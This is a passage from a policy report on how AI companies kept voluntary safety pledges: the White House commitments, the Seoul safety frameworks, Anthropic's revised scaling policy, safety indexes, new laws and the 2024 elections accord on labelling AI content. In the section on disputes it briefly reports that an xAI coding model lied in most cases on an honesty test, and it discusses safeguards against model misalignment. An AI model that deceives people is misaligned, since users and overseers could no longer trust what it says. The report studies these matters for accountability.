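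The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Membership itself earned a company two points, which accounts for about seven of the 33 percentage points between the groups. Members also include some of the richest AI developers, which can most easily afford staff to do safety work and write reports.

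### Where the scores mislead

A company may have scored zero for weight security only because it did not publish its defences. Wang and colleagues reply that the other companies could probably disclose something without harm, since at least one company had published enough to score on each of the three indicators on weights. That is a fair argument for disclosure, but it does not make the 11 zeros evidence of poor security. Meta's zero means even less, because Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models and had promised only to protect weights before release.

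In other places companies earned points for very little. The promise on outside testing covers all major releases, and eight companies scored one point for it. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned theirs by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. The researchers had chosen Cohere's Command R+, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 as flagships, but these models came out in 2024, so the event cannot have tested them. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal testing because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

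Some companies received points for work that did not apply to them. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI had no flagship model that generates sound or images, so the researchers gave each of them four points for watermarks. Those four points are more than a third of Inflection's total of 11. Without these default points, and similar ones for Palantir and Amazon, the mean score for all companies falls from 53% to about 50%.

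The researchers were stricter about which risks red-teaming should cover. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, because the criterion required tests for every listed risk. Google lacked tests of tool use and system interaction, and Microsoft lacked tests of whether a model can copy itself. But the companies that joined in September 2023 had promised to consider each risk only where it was relevant to the model. Adobe's flagship model makes images, so the company did not break its promise by not testing whether the model could replicate itself.

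Apple signed five months before the researchers' deadline, while the other companies signed at least 15 months before it. Apple had said that it would label AI-generated images, but it scored zero because it had not yet shown evidence of doing so. A later deadline might have helped it. Leaving Apple out raises the mean only to 56%, so its late signing hardly affects the overall result.

The scores are weakest as evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and a free course that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for a role in a child-safety task force documented in 2019, all before the White House asked for commitments. Many other points probably reflect work the companies would have done anyway. For example, every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model.

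A journalist using different evidence reached similar conclusions. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for outside reports. Both inquiries relied on the companies' own accounts, so their agreement is weaker support than if one had used internal records.

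### Vague promises and long supply chains

The companies promised to "protect children" and to advance privacy, but the White House never defined what would be enough, or how much red-teaming a company owed. Wang and colleagues cite the ambiguous wording, and doubts about how it applied to each company, as a core reason their two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

Companies could judge their own compliance because there was no agreed standard. Meta claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing its models' capabilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it rewarded outside reports, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

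A second difficulty is that a model often reaches its users through several companies. Microsoft offers its customers DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI developed. Both companies scored a point for a tool that helps people identify DALL-E images, though each could reasonably have considered this the other's job. The text of the commitments does not specify who should build or pay for such a tool.

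Scale AI's score shows how poorly one list of commitments fits companies with different roles. Scale was partly an evaluator, having red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 and run safety tests on other developers' models. The researchers gave it no red-teaming points for this work because they were judging Scale's own product, Donovan, a system for military and intelligence planning. Scale's total of 40% may be fair for Donovan, but it leaves out what is probably the company's largest contribution to safety.

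The researchers recommend that governments write promises with a specific goal and say what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also want each promise aimed at a particular company or role, and public progress reports, perhaps six months after signing. The White House had already moved in this direction with its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties suited to their platforms.

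None of these recommendations covers money. Even a precise promise assigned to the right company would leave that company to decide how much to spend, although it would show who had spent too little. The signers created one small common fund, the Societal Resilience Fund, into which Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for public education because they judged that the fund covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. None of the 16 companies met that indicator.

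### After the change of administration

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 that he would not honour the commitments in full. She expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but his administration did not undo the companies' promises. The commitments were meant to last until regulations replaced them, and the text does not specify which country's regulations would count.

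By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, including those on information sharing and research on bias. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice, and credited the discovery to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal showed a weakness in relying on companies' own publications, since Anthropic could have kept every promise while the evidence became harder to find. In their August 2025 study, Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a webpage that matched its commitments to its actions.

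In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained its own voluntary pledge, the White House Accord. Five of the six companies that signed it had also signed the 2023 commitments.

The 2025 scores cover how companies behaved under the administration that had asked for the promises. Nobody seems to have scored all 16 companies again on later evidence, and newer ratings such as the AI Safety Index use different criteria. The researchers published their search scripts and sources, so others could repeat the scoring to see whether companies disclosed less after 2024.

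## The 2024 Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies repeated the eight White House promises in one sentence and added a new one. Each company promised to decide in advance which risks it would not accept, plan what to do if a model came close to posing them, and publish the result as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge. The signers included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

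### What the signers promised

According to the text in AGORA, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. It also describes its safeguards and the steps it will take if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", a company that cannot keep the risk below its threshold will not develop or deploy the model at all.

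Suppose a company decides that it will not accept a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It tests each new model for that ability. As its models get better at biology, it adds filters that block requests for this kind of help and guards the weights more tightly. If testers keep getting past the filters, the company has to withhold the model. If even an unreleased model would be too dangerous, for example because thieves could copy it, the company has to stop developing it.

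The commitments apply only to developers and cover only their own frontier models, so they place no duties on evaluators or on software firms that build products on someone else's model.

The 16 signers in effect made separate promises with a common deadline, and each developer chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not name an assessor. Each company must explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks and its framework, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none do. The signers promised to "continually invest" in the work but named no amount and set up no fund.

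### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from around the deadline includes ten of the 16 first signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the xAI document as a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

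Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, but only the coding start-up Magic was on METR's list at that time. Nvidia was added later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks from the 20 signers. The number of original signers with a framework was still ten, although xAI had replaced its draft with a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

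The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's removal of its White House commitments, checked both whether the documents existed and what they contained. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker of February 2025 listed ten of the 16 first signers as failing to fulfil at least one part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something. Six organisations got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

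The pledge probably led some companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written, or at least to write them sooner. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, mentions such frameworks from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Seven of the other 13 original signers published one within about nine months, which is better evidence of an effect than most of the White House scores. It helped that anyone could check whether a signer had published the promised document by the deadline. The same post warned that few people paid attention to what such documents said or whether companies followed them, and that a company might publish a meaningless one without anybody noticing.

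### Twelve sets of thresholds

Because each company wrote its own thresholds, the frameworks are hard to compare. On biological weapons, the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 put the line in different places:

- Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.
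- Google compared the expected harm with a world without generative AI, and counted only harm on a severe scale.
- Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model that matched a rival's public product might not count.

A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. Cohere's framework covers mostly different dangers, such as malware and discriminatory decisions.

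According to METR's comparison, only six of the first 16 signers (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had put the strongest Seoul promise in writing by describing conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI had described conditions for halting deployment only, and Cohere had described no conditions for halting either.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so missing science does not fully explain the low scores. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate,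 and seven scored zero on internal audits. Most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as a pause.

These scores measure the frameworks against a standard that nobody at Seoul promised to meet, and Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, not what they did. But the scores also point to a problem with the pledge itself, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken its framework if the framework is vague enough.

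### Disputes over whether companies followed their frameworks

The Seoul signers promised to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of Google, OpenAI and xAI as in progress. The Anthropic entry relies on the company's own survey answer. Outside evidence comes mainly from disputes over particular models. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes three of them.

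The xAI case is the clearest because the company had set a numerical limit. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models, although the framework had no such exception. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

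OpenAI's dispute was over the meaning of one sentence in its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Under the framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the framework was ambiguous and that the misalignment safeguards were meant for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

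Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Based on the timing and the scores, Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used a frontier model for seven days before Google published its evaluations.

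The signers also promised to give trusted bodies, including their governments, information too sensitive to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. This does not clearly break the pledge, which requires sharing only "as appropriate". Google says it aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety.

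### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy's "if-then" commitments, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, and would pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels and activated the third level in May 2025, mainly to guard against people with modest resources making chemical or biological weapons.

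Anthropic had loosened the policy before. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six in October 2024. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced these changes and gave reasons, as the Seoul signers had promised.

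Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further by removing Anthropic's promise to pause whenever it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In the simple model of three parties and one result, by contrast, a party that keeps its promise alone still helps the group a little.

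The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its third-level protections in all circumstances. At higher levels, the old policy would have required security against theft by the most capable states, but this is now a recommendation to the industry.

Some commitments now depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors near the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their standard and delay its own models until it does. These promises resemble agreements in which countries match each other's emissions cuts. They depend on knowing what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell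 which situation applies.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outside experts must review the risk reports only under certain conditions, which no model met in February 2026. By July, the framework had reached version 3.4, which still included the roadmap, the risk reports and the appendix on competitors.

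### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' answers

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. By his account, the policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and a voluntary pause was never the aim.

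Karnofsky thinks the first aim partly succeeded. Anthropic's policy made many departments cooperate on filters that stop people from tricking the model into helping with weapons, and he believes the company would not otherwise have managed this so well. But the next levels would have required protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing, perhaps for years.

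According to Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, Anthropic's policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. He also doubts that a unilateral pause would have persuaded anybody. More than nine months after activating the third level, Anthropic could not show whether the biological risk from its models was low or high, so stopping might have looked like a false alarm.

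Karnofsky disagrees with the official explanation on one point. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, apparently because he doubts that any arrangement would get the other developers to slow down.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The critic argued that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had relied on that structure when making career decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but was surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what. Another defender of the change said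 that the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which had become very unlikely.

The old policy did contain an escape clause, in a footnote that Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. A careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional, but if employees were describing it as binding, the company can hardly blame outsiders for believing them.

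Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep, and they value the risk reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which the Seoul text does not require.

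Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is arguable. The signers said that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain the changes, which Anthropic did at length. But Anthropic has weakened a more important promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The signers made that promise without an exception for companies whose rivals do less.

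The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three say that developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

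### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The institute's index is the broadest recent attempt to grade developers. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. They also sent a survey to nine companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed it. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall score, in which an A is worth 4.

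| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Signed, framework public |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Signed, framework public |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Signed, framework public |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Signed, framework public |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Signed, no public framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not a signer |
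| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Signed, framework public |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not a signer |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed, no public framework |

One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for that grade.

Signing is associated with a good grade only when the company also publishes a framework. Z.ai and Mistral signed in Seoul but did no better on safety frameworks than Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign. Grades also change little when companies break or weaken their promises. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company still has the best grade for safety frameworks, and its overall score fell by only 0.01 from the 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose. The two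 editions are not strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work and one new reviewer joined the panel.

The evidence is mostly what companies choose to publish, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims. As with the White House scores, a low grade may reflect missing information more than bad conduct. The institute did not examine how well companies guard their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

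The panel's views matter too. Several members are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers who let others download their models and add their own safeguards. That may explain part of Mistral's score, but a company with downloadable models can still publish a safety framework.

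### From promise to law

California and the European Union have since made parts of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk and cover models the company uses only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

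The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter duties on those whose models could pose large-scale risks. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read.

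Both systems still let companies write much of what they must obey. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little in the document that binds them. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. A regulator who found Anthropic in full compliance would therefore learn little about whether it kept its more detailed voluntary promises. SB 53 also does not provide for independent checks on whether a company followed its framework. Later bills on audits would add them.

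These laws make it harder to tell what the pledge achieves. If OpenAI publishes a revised framework in 2027 and follows it, an outsider couldn't tell from the document whether the reason was its promise in Seoul, the risk of a fine in California or its business in Europe. The best evidence comes from the months between the Seoul and Paris summits, when no law yet required a framework, although some companies may have seen one coming. Signers that neither law covers could also provide evidence, as could companies that go beyond the legal minimum, if their extra promises predate the law.

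The pledge may also have influenced legislation. Anthropic counts SB 53, the European code and New York's RAISE Act among the successes of its policy, because legislators required frameworks of a kind that companies had already written voluntarily. That is plausible, but the companies' example also influenced the content of the laws, and legislators largely let companies choose their own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments had.

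## The 2024 elections accord and the labelling of AI content

The Seoul commitments placed duties only on developers. Three months earlier, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, companies that build image, video and voice generators had signed a pledge on fake recordings in elections, together with the social media platforms where people come across such recordings. That January, an apparently AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice had discouraged Democrats in New Hampshire from voting in the primary. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reports that an audio clip in Slovakia had appeared to capture a leading candidate claiming to rig the September 2023 election.

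PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that twenty companies signed at the launch, and the Munich Security Conference now lists 27. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, which clones voices, signed as developers. TikTok, Snap, X and LinkedIn signed mainly as deployers, since they show users other people's content. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are both developers and deployers. A few signers, such as the chip designer Arm, neither generate nor distribute AI content.

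### Eight promises and no common measure

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials said or did, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written text, research models or tools sold mainly to businesses.

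The signers made eight commitments that ran "through 2024". They agreed to develop ways to mark AI content or prove that content is authentic, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to it. They also agreed to share good practice with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and support public education.

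The accord's commitments are loosely worded where the companies depend on each other most. Developers promised to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic content, "as appropriate". Platforms promised to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content, and reading the developers' marks was one of several methods they might use. The accord has no budget, no rule about who pays for what, and no common measure, such as the share of AI images that should carry a label. Each signer acts in line with its own policies. The Munich Security Conference coordinates the signers and organises meetings, but the accord gives nobody the job of checking compliance.

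### How a mark becomes a label

When someone posts an AI-generated fake photograph of a candidate, users will see a label only if the AI developer marked the image, the mark survived until the platform checked for it, and the platform recognised it and displayed a label.

Developers mark images mainly with watermarks, which are part of the picture itself, or with metadata, which is stored in the file alongside it. Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on images from its AI, while Google's SynthID adds an invisible signal that software can detect, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). For metadata, many developers follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe helped to found. Stability AI, for instance, records the model's name and version and seals the record with a cryptographic certificate. The certificate makes the record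 hard to alter, but anyone can delete it or take a screenshot, which contains only the picture, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

Platforms can also strip metadata when they process an upload. If a platform reads the metadata before removing it, its own users may still see a label, but anyone who downloads the image and posts it elsewhere shares an unmarked copy. Platforms rely heavily on signals embedded by the tools that generate AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, describe using these signals to find such content.

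The losses at each step compound. Suppose people post 100 AI-generated images and developers have marked 80 of them. The mark survives in half of those, which leaves 40, and the platforms label 60% of the 40. Users then see a label on 24 of the 100 images.

If the developers marked every image, users would still see only 30 labels. They would see 40 if the platforms read every surviving mark, and 48 if every mark survived. To get 80 labels, the companies would need a success rate of about 93% at every step. Unlike with a weakest-link target, any party can improve the result alone, but its work adds less the worse the others do, and marking images adds no labels on a platform that ignores the marks.

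### What the signers reported

Most of the evidence on what the signers did in 2024 comes from three requests for information. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord's website collected progress reports that September, and in December the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 signers. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half answered either of the other requests. Warner saw promise in the replies but also "areas for significant improvement", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024).

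The Brennan Center (2025) rated each signer on each commitment as met, partially met or not met, and kept the best rating from the three reports. By its ratings, Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments. Meta, Microsoft and TikTok met six, LinkedIn met two, and the data storage company NetApp, which never reported, met none.

The ratings in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reflect the companies' reports more than their conduct. The Center accepted every claim without checking it, and 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report.

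Some of the credit also rests on evidence about another pledge, the White House commitments. In December the Center asked companies that had signed both pledges about the two together, and the replies mix them. Amazon (2025) answered without mentioning elections. Inflection went through the eight White House promises one by one, and the Center rated those answers against the elections accord. OpenAI's perfect score rests partly on general safety testing by outside evaluators, which the company had listed under the White House commitments. In its two earlier reports, the Center had found nothing about assessing existing models for election risks.

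In the part of its reply that concerns the accord, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the American election. It also reported no sign that anyone had used its models for an election influence campaign that went viral or built a lasting audience. The refusals show that people wanted such images and that a filter blocked many requests. But some requests were surely jokes, and OpenAI did not say how many got through.

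Of the videos TikTok removed under its integrity and authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024, it reported finding more than 97% before any user reported them. That figure covers every kind of violation, not just AI content, and leaves out videos that TikTok never found. TikTok also said in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling their own AI content. Meta, which did not answer the Center, reported in the same update that it had begun labelling images from other companies' generators in May 2024.

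Without an agreed measure, even one company's figures can be hard to compare. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that its training on deceptive AI had reached more than 4,700 people, and in January 2025 that it had reached "over three thousand". Microsoft may have counted different courses each time.

The closest thing to a shared budget was Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund. By January 2025, one of its grants had paid for AI training for election authorities in 26 countries. The fund did not pay anyone to check on the signers. The Brennan Center recommended that signers of any future accord pay into a common pool for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society.

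### What deceptive AI did to the 2024 elections

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, also concluded that the feared disruption had not happened, and partly credited AI companies and public policy.

The accord probably deserves only a little of the credit for the labelling of AI content. Meta had been labelling its own AI images since 2023, and had required political advertisers to disclose AI content since January 2024. Other measures came soon after the signing, such as in May 2024, when TikTok began reading C2PA marks and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee. The accord may have hastened these steps, though C2PA had been recruiting companies for years. None of these measures would have stopped the fake Biden message, because it reached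 voters by telephone, where no platform could show a label.

The Center argues that election results are the wrong test, because fake recordings can erode trust in what people see and hear without changing who wins. This loss of trust is plausible but harder to measure, and it makes the labels matter beyond any one election.

### Counting the labels

The signers' reports give little idea of how often users saw a label. Journalists and academics have since measured this by posting AI content and checking whether the platforms labelled it.

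For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest, which had not signed the accord, labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

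Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested a wider range of tools that September. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools could not make both. They posted the files from an empty account, putting only the eight videos on YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

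| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

In September the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, but the platforms labelled only about 65% of the uploads of those files. The samples are so small that a single file moves YouTube's rate by more than 12 points, and the two audits used different mixes of tools. Instagram's jump is still too large to attribute to chance. All four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube missed all the OpenAI files they received.

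Both audits took place after the accord's commitments had expired, so a missing label does not show that a signer broke them. But the results suggest that the Brennan Center's ratings are a poor guide to labelling. LinkedIn, which had met two commitments, tied for first place in March, while YouTube, whose owner had met all eight, labelled about half.

The audits were also an easy test, because the testers uploaded files straight from the tools and did not try to hide their origin. To study ordinary use, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they found 43 realistic fakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. The fakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. They counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

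They also downloaded their own test posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added a mark of its own, so a copy taken from another platform would often carry less evidence of its origin when reposted elsewhere.

### Everyone did something

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's technical standards body, explained many of the March failures in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Meta marked its AI images with IPTC photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA's standard. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC mark, and LinkedIn only C2PA's. Pinterest read both but could not handle Google's version.

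An image from Meta's generator therefore went unlabelled on LinkedIn, even though Meta had marked it and LinkedIn labelled content with C2PA marks. Neither company would have broken the accord, since Meta had promised to work toward marking AI content and LinkedIn had promised to seek to detect it. A joint target, such as labels on 90% of marked images across all the signers' platforms, would have made the missing label a failure for both companies. It would also have given them a reason to agree on a format, or to follow the IPTC's advice that developers use both formats.

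A small shared budget could have exposed the mismatch early, because the test only required someone to upload a few files from each developer to each platform. One journalist did roughly this over a few weeks, but no signer was responsible for testing the whole chain. Having one company own both the developer and the platform did not solve the problem either. Google and Meta both missed content made with their own tools.

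Indicator put its first results to the companies. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute them and described labelling as a work in progress, while Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said that many platforms read the marks but sometimes use them only internally.

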